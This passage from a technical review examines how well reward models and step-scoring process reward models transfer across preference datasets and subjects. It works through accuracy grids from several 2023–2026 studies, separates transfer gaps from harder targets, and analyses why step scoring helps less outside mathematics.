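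*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) compares reward models trained on the two halves of the Anthropic data. On pairs labelled for helpfulness, the model trained on helpfulness scored 72.6% and the model trained on harmlessness scored 49.5%, a transfer gap of 23.1 points that left the second model no better than guessing. Both halves come from the same project and contain short chat replies, so the change of criterion is probably the main cause, though the prompts also differ because some conversations were meant to provoke harm. A model trained on both halves scored 68.2%, recovering most of the loss.

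In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) tested transfer between role-play, casual chat and text creation tasks. The data was almost entirely Chinese, and the reward models were built on a small model with 1.8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Role-play | Casual chat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Casual chat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
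| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

The six transfer gaps average 5.5 points, which is most of the specialists' advantage over chance. On average, they scored 6.4 points above chance on their own tasks and 0.9 points above chance on the others, so they kept about 14% of that advantage. A gap in points therefore means little without the accuracy of the model trained on the target task.

Quan concludes that data from other tasks can interfere with learning, since the model trained on all three tasks did worse on each one than that task's specialist. But the specialists had hardly learned their own tasks, even though annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time and the more elaborate training method Quan proposes reached 68% on role-play. The grid is therefore weak evidence of how a competent specialist would transfer.

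### Six datasets and two model families

Le and colleagues published a much larger grid of these experiments in May 2026. They mainly studied whether a small model's labels can train a larger model. For comparison, they also trained large reward models on the datasets' own labels, which they call gold labels. These models provide a cleaner test of transfer than the older studies do. The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

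The experiment uses three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tests transfer only within each group. HelpSteer3 covers the most varied subjects. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), its pairs cover general questions, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Training pairs | Test pairs | Prompt length | Preferred response length |
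|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Crowdworkers' choices | 115,396 | 2,332 | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators | 17,708 | 915 | 565 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions | 53,748 | 1,728 | 182 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Crowdworkers' choices | 42,254 | 2,298 | 149 | 38 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which response is safer | 26,874 | 1,222 | 61 | 82 |
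| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 7,862 | 973 | 137 | 47 |

Le and colleagues split each training set in half for their main experiment, so the gold-label models probably saw about half of these pairs. They didn't make the sets the same size, and Anthropic Helpful is nearly fifteen times as large as RAIL.

The next two tables give the pairwise accuracy of the gold-label models, averaged over three training runs. Each cell has the Llama result first and the Qwen result second.

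| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 / 79.23 | 60.98 / 58.40 | 73.50 / 71.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.76 / 65.36 | 72.64 / 71.31 | 71.47 / 75.23 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.26 / 69.73 | 64.67 / 62.99 | 77.31 / 77.43 |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54 / 72.72 | 92.64 / 93.21 | 90.24 / 87.46 |
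| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.88 / 64.53 | 89.28 / 88.05 | 81.19 / 81.50 |
| RAIL | 70.23 / 69.58 | 96.48 / 95.34 | 91.06 / 91.98 |

Differences of about one point mean little, because the sampling error on test sets of this size is roughly as large. The standard deviations the paper reports across the three runs are a poor guide to the noise. Of the 36 values for the gold-label models, 14 are either 0.72 or 0.77 and none is above 0.77, which is odd for independent training runs.

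### Separating the transfer gap from a harder target

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.34% on its own test set and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. It is tempting to call the whole drop of 18.36 points a failure of transfer. But a Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.64% there, so part of the drop comes from the target being harder. Write $A(S,T)$ for the accuracy on target $T$ of a model trained on source $S$. Then

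$$A(S,S) - A(S,T) = \underbrace{\big[A(S,S) - A(T,T)\big]}_{\text{harder target}} + \underbrace{\big[A(T,T) - A(S,T)\big]}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

The total drop is $18.36 = 6.70 + 11.66$. The first term, about 36% of the drop, reflects a harder target, and the second, about 64%, is the transfer gap. A target can count as harder for several reasons, including noisier labels, response pairs that are closer in quality, and a target-trained model that learned its own dataset less well.

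The raw drop can be badly misleading without this step. The Llama model trained on RAIL drops even more when tested on Anthropic Harmless, by 20.83 points, from 91.06% to 70.23%. A model trained on Anthropic Harmless scores only 72.54% on that dataset, so 18.52 points of the drop reflect the harder target and the transfer gap is 2.31 points. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless gains 17.70 points when tested on RAIL but still scores slightly below the RAIL-trained model.

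Le and colleagues calculate a mean transfer gap of 5.22 points over all 24 combinations of source, target and model family. The mean gap is much larger for the helpfulness datasets (8.4 points) than for the harmlessness datasets (2.0 points). Models trained on the target helpfulness dataset average 76.2%, or 26.2 points above chance, so a model trained on a different helpfulness dataset keeps about two thirds of that advantage.

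With ordinary training, replacing the gold labels with a small model's labels lowered performance on the target by a further 1.15 points on average. The paper's proposed anchoring method reduced this extra drop to 0.23 points. In this study, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the source of the labels.

The small models that supplied those labels were also trained on gold labels, so the same calculation applies to them. The Llama models have 1 billion parameters and the Qwen models have 1.7 billion, and their mean transfer gap is 6.6 points. Larger models seem to transfer somewhat better, but not in every case. When trained on HelpSteer3, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 58.40% on Anthropic Helpful, slightly below the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 59.43%.

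### Asymmetries and a reversal

Transfer between two datasets often works better in one direction. Llama loses 3.81 points going from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback but 8.08 going from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3. UltraFeedback is the easiest helpfulness target for both families. Models trained on other datasets trail by 2 to 6 points on it, compared with 8 to 14 points on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. One possible reason is that its response lengths fall between the very short ones in Anthropic Helpful and the long ones in HelpSteer3. Another is that its labels come from GPT-4, which may apply a more uniform standard than a crowd of human annotators. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

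The choice of training dataset matters more for harmlessness. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF trail by 8 to 10 points on both other test sets, while RAIL and Anthropic Harmless transfer to each other with gaps of 1 to 5 points. Those two have similar prompt and response lengths, so they may contain similar kinds of conversation.

The strangest result is that the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF does worst on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. With Llama, it scores 89.28%, compared with 92.64% for the model trained on Anthropic Harmless and 96.48% for the model trained on RAIL. The transfer gaps are therefore negative, at −3.36 and −7.20 points. The order is the same with Qwen3-8B.

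RAIL's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, because 7.20 points is 88 of the 1,222 test pairs and the result holds for both model families. More data can't explain the lead, since RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets. A simple preference for short replies can't explain it either. The preferred response is the longer one in 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would be right at most 62% of the time.

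An accuracy of 96.48% implies that the test labels are consistent and follow a standard that models can learn from other harmlessness data, so the weakness probably comes from training on PKU-SafeRLHF. Other results in the paper support this. A Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs relabelled by a small model scored 90.83%, more than the one trained on the gold labels. The score rose to 93.86% with labels from a more elaborate procedure, in which the large model writes out reasons and the small one decides. Qwen improved in the same order, from 88.05% with gold labels to 88.79% with the small model's labels and 91.33% with those from the elaborate procedure.

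Perhaps the original training labels are noisier than the test labels, or many training pairs contain responses of nearly equal quality, from which the model learned exceptions instead of the general rule. The small model's labels are also probabilities rather than firm choices, which can reduce overfitting even if the original labels are fine. Inspecting a sample of training and test pairs by hand would help decide between these explanations.

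The reversal lowers the mean transfer gap. The gap is measured against the target-trained model as a reference for achievable performance, and on PKU-SafeRLHF this reference is too low. Excluding the four combinations with PKU-SafeRLHF as the target raises the mean gap from 5.22 to 7.4 points.

### What changes between the datasets

All of these gaps come from datasets in one broad category. A model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful still has to pick the more helpful reply, so the grid measures a smaller change than, say, moving from summarisation to mathematics.

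Even so, nearly everything else changes at once between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. The average prompt shrinks from 565 tokens to 162, and the average preferred response from 389 to 56. The labels change from graded preferences to plain choices, and different people made them under different instructions. The 11.66-point gap therefore combines shifts in prompts, responses and criteria, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't determine how much each contributes.

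The preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and in 56% of pairs in both HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. A general preference for longer responses would be about equally useful on all three datasets, so it can't explain why models perform so much worse when moved from one to another. A more specific bias, such as rewarding detail that makes sense only in long answers, could still be part of the cause.

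### A second grid with larger gaps

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) is mainly about scoring unfinished responses, but it also includes a smaller grid of train-and-test results for ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models. The datasets include HH-RLHF, the full Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, and Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

| Trained on | HH-RLHF | Skywork | UltraFeedback |
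|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.2 | 74.0 | 71.1 |
| Skywork | 61.9 | 92.6 | 71.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.1 | 82.6 | 81.1 |

The mean transfer gap is 12.1 points, more than twice the figure from Le and colleagues. The largest gap is on Skywork, where the model trained on HH-RLHF trails the Skywork-trained model by 18.6 points. Looking only at changes in accuracy would miss this gap, because the HH-RLHF model scores slightly higher on Skywork (74.0%) than on its own test set (72.2%).

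The gaps may be larger partly because HH-RLHF mixes two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on UltraFeedback trails by 14.1 points on the full dataset, whereas the comparable Llama model in the grid by Le and colleagues trailed by 8.0 points on the helpfulness half alone. If the first model also gets about 65% of the helpfulness pairs right, and the halves are about equal in size, its accuracy on the harmlessness pairs must be around 51% or 52%. That would fit the 2023 result for the opposite direction, in which a model trained on harmlessness got 49.5% on helpfulness.

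The in-domain accuracy of 92.6% on Skywork also calls for caution, because it is far above the usual agreement between human labellers. Either the Skywork pairs are unusually clear-cut, or they contain regularities that a model can pick up without learning much about quality in general. In the second case, part of the 18.6-point gap would come from models learning that dataset's quirks.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) takes 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by users' votes. It trains only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama model and tests every version on UltraFeedback. Unlike Le and colleagues' experiment, it uses the same number of pairs from each source, so quantity can't explain the differences between them. Good accuracy required wide score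 margins and training data that covered the kinds of comparison in the test set. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

### Experiments across task boundaries since 2025

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 test transfer between clearly different tasks with this much control. An ideal experiment would train separate copies of one starting model on equal numbers of preference pairs from summarisation, dialogue and code, then test each copy on all three tasks. Quan's 2024 experiment has roughly this design, but its models were too weak to support strong conclusions. Zhu and colleagues trained on code alone, but they started with a reward model that already had general training, so their experiment can't substitute for the ideal one either.

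The closest recent case is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which trained one reward model on its English pairs, covering general questions, science and engineering, and code, and another only on its multilingual pairs. It tested both on RM-Bench, the benchmark that separates content from style.

| Trained on | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 |
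| Multilingual pairs | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 |

The multilingual model trails by only 2.5 points on code and 2.1 on maths, although it was not trained on the dedicated code and science subsets. It leads by 10.8 points on chat. This may be because it seems to depend much less on how elaborately a response is presented, as its easy and hard scores differ by 6.5 points, compared with 21.0 for the English model. On JudgeBench, another benchmark, the English model leads by 73.7% to 69.4%, so neither training set is better overall.

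RM-Bench is a new target for both models, so these differences are not strictly transfer gaps. The English model also trained on three subsets and the multilingual model on one, and some of the multilingual pairs may concern technical subjects. Still, the comparison suggests that a reward model can judge code and maths reasonably well without training data collected for those tasks, at least when its other data is varied.

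Translation allows a cleaner test because it changes the language of each pair of answers but keeps people's original preferences. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), reward models trained on English Reddit answers scored between 57% and 68% on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. That was 0 to 17 points better than the language model without preference training, depending on the forum and language. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) trains reward models for images and text on one dataset and tests them on others, using three datasets that all concern common tasks such as captioning and answering questions about pictures.

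Other studies train the model on a small amount of data from the target task. *GRAM* (2025) adapts a general reward model to the OpenAI summarisation data with 3,000 labelled pairs and gets about the same accuracy as training on 92,000. The experiment measures how few labelled pairs a team needs to close a transfer gap, but a team with no labels for its new task can't use this method.

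## Step-by-step reward models trained on mathematics and tested elsewhere

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Most public ones were trained on mathematics, and researchers have since tested them on law, biology, history and programming. These tests measure transfer between less similar tasks than the helpfulness datasets do.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in maths solutions. In an early test of transfer, its process model performed well at picking the best of 100 solutions to each of 224 recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. But these subjects are closely related, and the exams mostly call for calculation. Transfer may be limited even within maths. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process models typically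 fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the two collections that supply most of their training data.

### From step scores to a chosen answer

A process model gives a solution with $k$ steps the scores $p_1, \dots, p_k$, each between 0 and 1. To compare whole solutions, researchers reduce these scores to a single weight $w$, usually in one of three ways:

$$w_{\min} = \min_i p_i, \qquad w_{\text{last}} = p_k, \qquad w_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i.$$

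Taking the minimum score reflects the idea that one wrong step ruins an argument. Averaging can obscure such a step, since nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 still average 0.82. Using the last score relies on that score reflecting earlier mistakes.

The weights can then decide a vote. In plain majority voting, a language model writes $N$ solutions to a question and the most common final answer wins. Weighted majority voting adds up the weights of the solutions that reach each answer, and the answer with the largest total wins:

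$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} w_i.$$

Here is an invented example with five solutions to a multiple-choice question.

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 2 | A | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
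| 5 | B | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Total for A | | | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.83 |
| Total for B | | | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.67 |

Plain voting picks A by three votes to two. Weighting each vote by the solution's lowest step score picks B, because every solution that ends in A contains a low-scoring step. Weighting by the last step score or the average still picks A.

If a reward model gives every solution the same weight, weighted voting is the same as plain voting. A gain of zero over plain voting therefore suggests that the scores carry no useful information. Voting also protects the result from a poor reward model. Best-of-N doesn't, because with random scores it picks a random solution, which is usually less accurate than a majority vote.

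### Maths-trained models on 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested maths-trained process reward models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to about 150 questions per category. The table shows the accuracy of plain majority voting with 16 solutions per question, and the points each reward model adds when each solution's vote is weighted by its lowest step score. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained on PRM800K. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on step labels from all 14 categories.

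| Subject | Plain vote | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
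| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |
| All | 57.15 | +1.02 | +1.01 | +4.07 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM adds 4.80 points in maths and 2.94 in physics, but only 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. Across the nine categories that Zeng and colleagues class as far from maths, it adds 0.40 points. Its scores evidently do little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones in those subjects.

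The figures for single subjects are rough. With 150 questions, one question is worth 0.67 points, so the gain in maths amounts to about seven questions and the gain in physics to about four. Still, the pattern recurs across the five maths-trained models in the paper's full results. They gain between 1.7 and 4.8 points in maths, between 2.3 and 3.3 in physics, and between −0.3 and 0.5 in philosophy. (They all scored the same solutions, so these aren't five independent tests.)

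Under best-of-N, none of the public maths models beat plain majority voting outside maths, even in the four subjects closest to it. A maths-trained model is harmless in law or history only as long as the vote mostly determines the answer, as it does in weighted voting, so weighted voting results alone would understate the risk.

### Step labels for the other subjects

To retrain a model on all 14 categories, Zeng and colleagues needed step labels for subjects that had none. They took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, at most 500 per category, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each, and kept 84,098 solutions after filtering. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. Its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The researchers labeled every step before the first bad one as right and discarded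 every step after it.

They checked 90 of these solutions by hand. They agreed with the labeller on 83% of the solutions it had marked fully correct and 70% of those it had marked as containing an error. From this they estimate that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels, compared with roughly 80% for the human-labelled PRM800K. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions from the prompt, agreement on the first group fell from 83% to 7%. The method therefore seems to depend on having an answer key, but because they removed both at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

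Retraining on these labels raised the average gain over plain voting from 1.01 to 4.07 points, and from 0.86 to 3.31 in the subjects far from maths. Law improved most, from 0.97 to 7.93. (The paper's abstract puts Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain in law at 1.3 points, but the detailed results give it 0.35 and give 1.31 to another model, Math-Shepherd, so the abstract probably mixes up the two.)

In law, the maths-trained LlamaPRM800K achieves only an eighth of VersaPRM's gain, which looks like a real failure of transfer. In history it achieves nearly half, because VersaPRM gains little there either. A shortage of data may be one reason for VersaPRM's small gain in history. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reused the dataset, reports only 81 history questions in the training set, compared with 500 in law.

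Only part of VersaPRM's improvement comes from learning new subjects. Its gain in maths also rose, from 3.00 to 6.47 points, although it started from a model already trained on maths. The new labels cover multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark as the test and solutions by the same language model, so retraining also removed a difference in format and style between the training and test data. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by training one model on only the maths part of the new data and another on an equally large random mix of subjects. The mixed version did better both in maths and elsewhere, so familiarity with the format can't explain the whole improvement. However, the mix included the subjects in the test, so this comparison doesn't measure how well a model does on a subject it has never seen.

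A version that started from the ordinary Llama model, with no earlier training on maths steps, did about as well as VersaPRM outside maths. PRM800K's step labels apparently added almost nothing in other subjects once labels for those subjects were available.

### From maths to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about transfer to programming. They trained two process models from the same general language model, Qwen2.5-72B. One learned from maths solutions in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, filtered to keep only steps where several language models agreed on the error's location. The other learned from programming problems for which language models had written the reasoning and code and labelled the steps. Each then chose the best of eight programs, or of four for the slowest generator. Each table cell lists,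 in order, the percentage of problems solved with majority voting, the maths-trained model and the code-trained model.

| Programs written by | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.5 / 86.0 / 84.2 | 73.7 / 77.3 / 78.6 | 15.6 / 22.6 / 18.7 | 50.7 / 54.2 / 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.8 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 77.6 / 78.8 / 78.4 | 28.2 / 30.3 / 29.7 | 59.4 / 60.1 / 60.1 |
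| QwQ-32B-Preview | 86.8 / 89.6 / 86.0 | 76.0 / 76.2 / 79.6 | 40.1 / 41.9 / 41.9 | 54.6 / 54.2 / 53.1 |

The maths-trained model beats the code-trained one in eight of the twelve comparisons, loses two and ties two. On average, voting solves 60.8% of the problems, the maths-trained model 63.6% and the code-trained model 62.6%. Many of the differences are small. For example, HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the difference between 86.0% and 84.2% is three problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good, which is a fair reading of these results.

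A maths-trained model may match a code-trained model on code because it transfers very well or because the code-trained model is weak. The second explanation should be taken seriously here because the code labels came from a language model, while the maths labels came partly from people and passed a strict filter. A better code-trained model might have beaten the maths-trained one on code. The same concern applied to the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, where models trained on other data beat the one trained on the target dataset.

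Chen and colleagues also looked for a shared pattern behind the two models' choices. They used gradients to measure how similarly a language model's weights respond to two sets of answers. Maths answers picked by the maths model and code answers picked by the code model had a similarity of 30.95, against 26.75 for unselected answers. In one example, answers that reconsider an earlier step received higher scores. These results fit the idea that both models reward a common style of careful reasoning, but the style could also be superficial. Counting how often the two models choose the same program would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report this.

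### Whether the two findings conflict

Part of the contrast arises because the voting baseline is easier for a reward model to beat on code than on MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, voting among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 50.3% to 57.5%. Voting among eight programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised the average from 54.1% to only 55.4%, perhaps because two correct programs rarely look the same.

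But a weak baseline can't explain the whole result. Best-of-N with random scores would match the accuracy of a single program, which averages 58.8% across the twelve comparisons. The maths-trained model reached 63.6%, so its scores clearly contain information about code. Both studies also include a model trained on the target domain, and comparing the maths-trained model with it partly avoids the baseline problem. The maths-trained model is 0.9 points ahead of the code-trained one on code, while LlamaPRM800K is 2.5 points behind VersaPRM in the subjects far from maths.

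The remaining difference could come from the subject or from the size of the model. Code resembles maths in that a careful reader can often check a step from the solution alone, whereas a step in a history answer may depend on a fact the solution doesn't state. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides some evidence for this resemblance. When language models judged their own solutions, checking the steps worked better than judging only the outcome in both maths and coding. The maths models in Zeng and colleagues' test barely helped with computer science questions, but those questions are a poor substitute for a test on code because they are multiple-choice rather than programming tasks, and even VersaPRM gained only 2.80 points on them.

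Chen and colleagues' reward models have 72 billion parameters, while Zeng and colleagues' have about eight billion. This difference matters because a larger language model starts with more knowledge of programming, law and history, and may need step labels only to learn what a judgment should look like. Testing the 72-billion-parameter maths model on MMLU-Pro would distinguish between the two explanations, but neither team did this.

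Results on code were less favourable in an earlier study. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on chat, maths and code together, but gave one version step labels for the maths problems. That version was consistently better than the outcome-only version at picking maths solutions from 64 candidates. On LiveCodeBench, the step labels helped the model with nine billion parameters and hurt the one with 32 billion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they hurt the smaller model and helped the larger one. Both versions had already been trained on code with outcome labels, so the experiment tested whether maths step labels improve a model already trained on the target task, and it found no reliable benefit.

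The studies are compatible. A process model trained on maths can be useful for code and physics, but there is no good evidence that it is useful for law, philosophy or history. Subject is only a rough guide to transfer, because steps within one subject can differ in kind. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, compared GPT-5-Mini, a general model, with their own process model for science. GPT-5-Mini was nearly as good at judging ordinary steps, but much worse at judging steps that call a software tool.

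### Whether scoring steps helps outside maths

All of these studies assume that scoring steps is a good idea, and in maths the evidence mostly supports this. Lee and colleagues tested whether the assumption holds outside maths by training outcome and process models under a common protocol, with a scalar and a generative version of each. The generative models write out a check of the solution, and their score is the probability they then assign to the verdict "Yes".

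With human labels for maths from PRM800K, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model at best-of-N, and the generative models beat both. The researchers then trained all four types on Zeng and colleagues' labels for 14 subjects. The next table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when each model picks the best of 16 solutions.

| Solutions written by | Plain vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Generative outcome | Generative process |
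|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.35 | 61.13 | 60.32 | 65.29 | 59.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.51 | 67.96 | 68.02 | 70.06 | 67.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.54 | 64.93 | 64.88 | 69.96 | 64.34 |
| gemma-2-9b | 55.01 | 61.93 | 61.27 | 64.59 | 62.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.04 | 72.18 | 72.63 | 76.02 | 73.79 |

The generative outcome model scores highest in every row, with an average of 69.2%. The scalar outcome model averages 65.6% and the scalar process model 65.4%, so the advantage that step labels gave in maths disappears. The generative process model averages 65.5%, level with the two scalar models, although Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive. It does lag at smaller samples, averaging 60.9% with four solutions per question, against 62.1% for the scalar process model.

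The generative outcome model also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside its training data. On medical and legal exams, it led on solutions written by one of the two models tested and roughly tied with the generative process model on solutions written by the other. However, it took about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than a hundred times as long as a scalar model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject, because the quality of the labels changed too. People labelled the maths steps, while a language model labelled the rest with about 75% accuracy. Lee and colleagues added artificial errors to the PRM800K labels and found that the scalar process model was highly sensitive to them. Yet relabelling the multi-domain data with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the step labels, improved the scalar process model by only one point at best-of-16. Noisy labels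 are probably one cause among several.

### The argument that step errors add up

Lee and colleagues' main explanation is that process models get worse as solutions get longer. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps, and let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right given that all the earlier ones are. The probability that the whole solution is right is the product of these, $f = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_T$. A process model estimates each factor as $\hat{u}_t$ and multiplies the estimates to get $\hat{f}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of errors:

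$$\log \hat{f} - \log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = \log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t.$$

The proof assumes that the random part of these errors has an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$. It also assumes that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and that no two closer ones have a covariance below $-\rho$, which limits how far they can cancel. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat{f} - \log f)^2\big] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

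so if $\sigma^2$ exceeds $2k\rho$, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to length. If the step errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. An error of 0.5 means that the estimated probability is off by a factor of about 1.65. The generative process model has an even higher lower bound, because sampling its written checks adds noise at every step.

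For outcome models, the corresponding theorem gives a limit that doesn't depend on $T$, but it assumes that the variance of an outcome model's error stays bounded however long the solution is. This assumption is most of what needs to be proved, since a long solution may also be harder to judge as a whole.

The theorem also concerns the product of step scores, while the main experiments use the minimum. The minimum has a similar problem for a different reason. If a model wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will mark down at least one step in 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step ones. In practice, the product and the minimum performed almost identically, with 64.9% each on the solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the step scores gave 63.6%, and using only the last score gave 64.2%.

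The measurements only partly support the argument. When Lee and colleagues grouped solutions by length, process models fell well behind outcome models on the longer ones. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over plain voting was −0.61 for the generative process model. For the scalar process model it was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few subjects, even though the theorem applies equally to both models.

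The generative process model's trouble with length is better explained by how its training data was filtered. Lee and colleagues had another language model write checks of solutions, and kept a check only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances for a mismatch. The filter kept only 28% of solutions (13.5% in engineering), compared with 51% for the generative outcome model. The process model therefore trained on much shorter solutions than those in the test, a response shift created by the training method itself. A looser filter removed about a third of this difference in length, but raised best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.6 points.

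Process models also did particularly badly at predicting that a final answer was right when the solution contained a mistake, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Such solutions make up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Arguably, the models aren't misjudging these solutions, because they were trained to favour solutions in which every step is right, while the test counts only the final answer.

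Some length bias seems to transfer between subjects. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method, designed for maths, that corrects step scores for the influence of length. Applied to VersaPRM, it raised accuracy in all six other categories tested, including philosophy and biology.

### Training on one subject at a time

None of these comparisons shows which subjects transfer to which. *ContextPRM* (2025) comes closest, with a grid in which each row is a model trained on one MMLU-Pro category and each column is a test category. Unlike ordinary process reward models, these models score each step from only the question, the previous step and the step itself. Their training labels also differ, because GPT-4o-mini rechecked Zeng and colleagues' solutions for steps that don't follow from what came before, as well as for plain errors. It marked the first error earlier than the original labels did in 43% of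 the solutions.

Averaged over the test categories, training on psychology gave a gain of 3.6 points over plain voting, philosophy 3.4, health 2.9, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. In the same paper's runs, VersaPRM, trained on every category, gained 2.7 points on average. A few thousand solutions in one well-chosen subject therefore gave a larger gain with the new method than the whole dataset did with the old one. These figures come from different runs than the earlier table and aren't comparable with it.

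*ContextPRM* attributes the differences between rows to how much logic each subject demands, with philosophy, psychology and health demanding more than history and physics. It is odd to class physics as a subject of facts and health as one of logic, and there are simpler explanations. All the models started from LlamaPRM800K, so each row measures the effect of adding one more subject to a maths-trained model. Physics may have added little because it is close to maths, as the paper also suggests. History had the least data, with 1,275 solutions. The amount of data can't explain everything, though, since philosophy had fewer solutions than physics (3,125 compared with 6,680).

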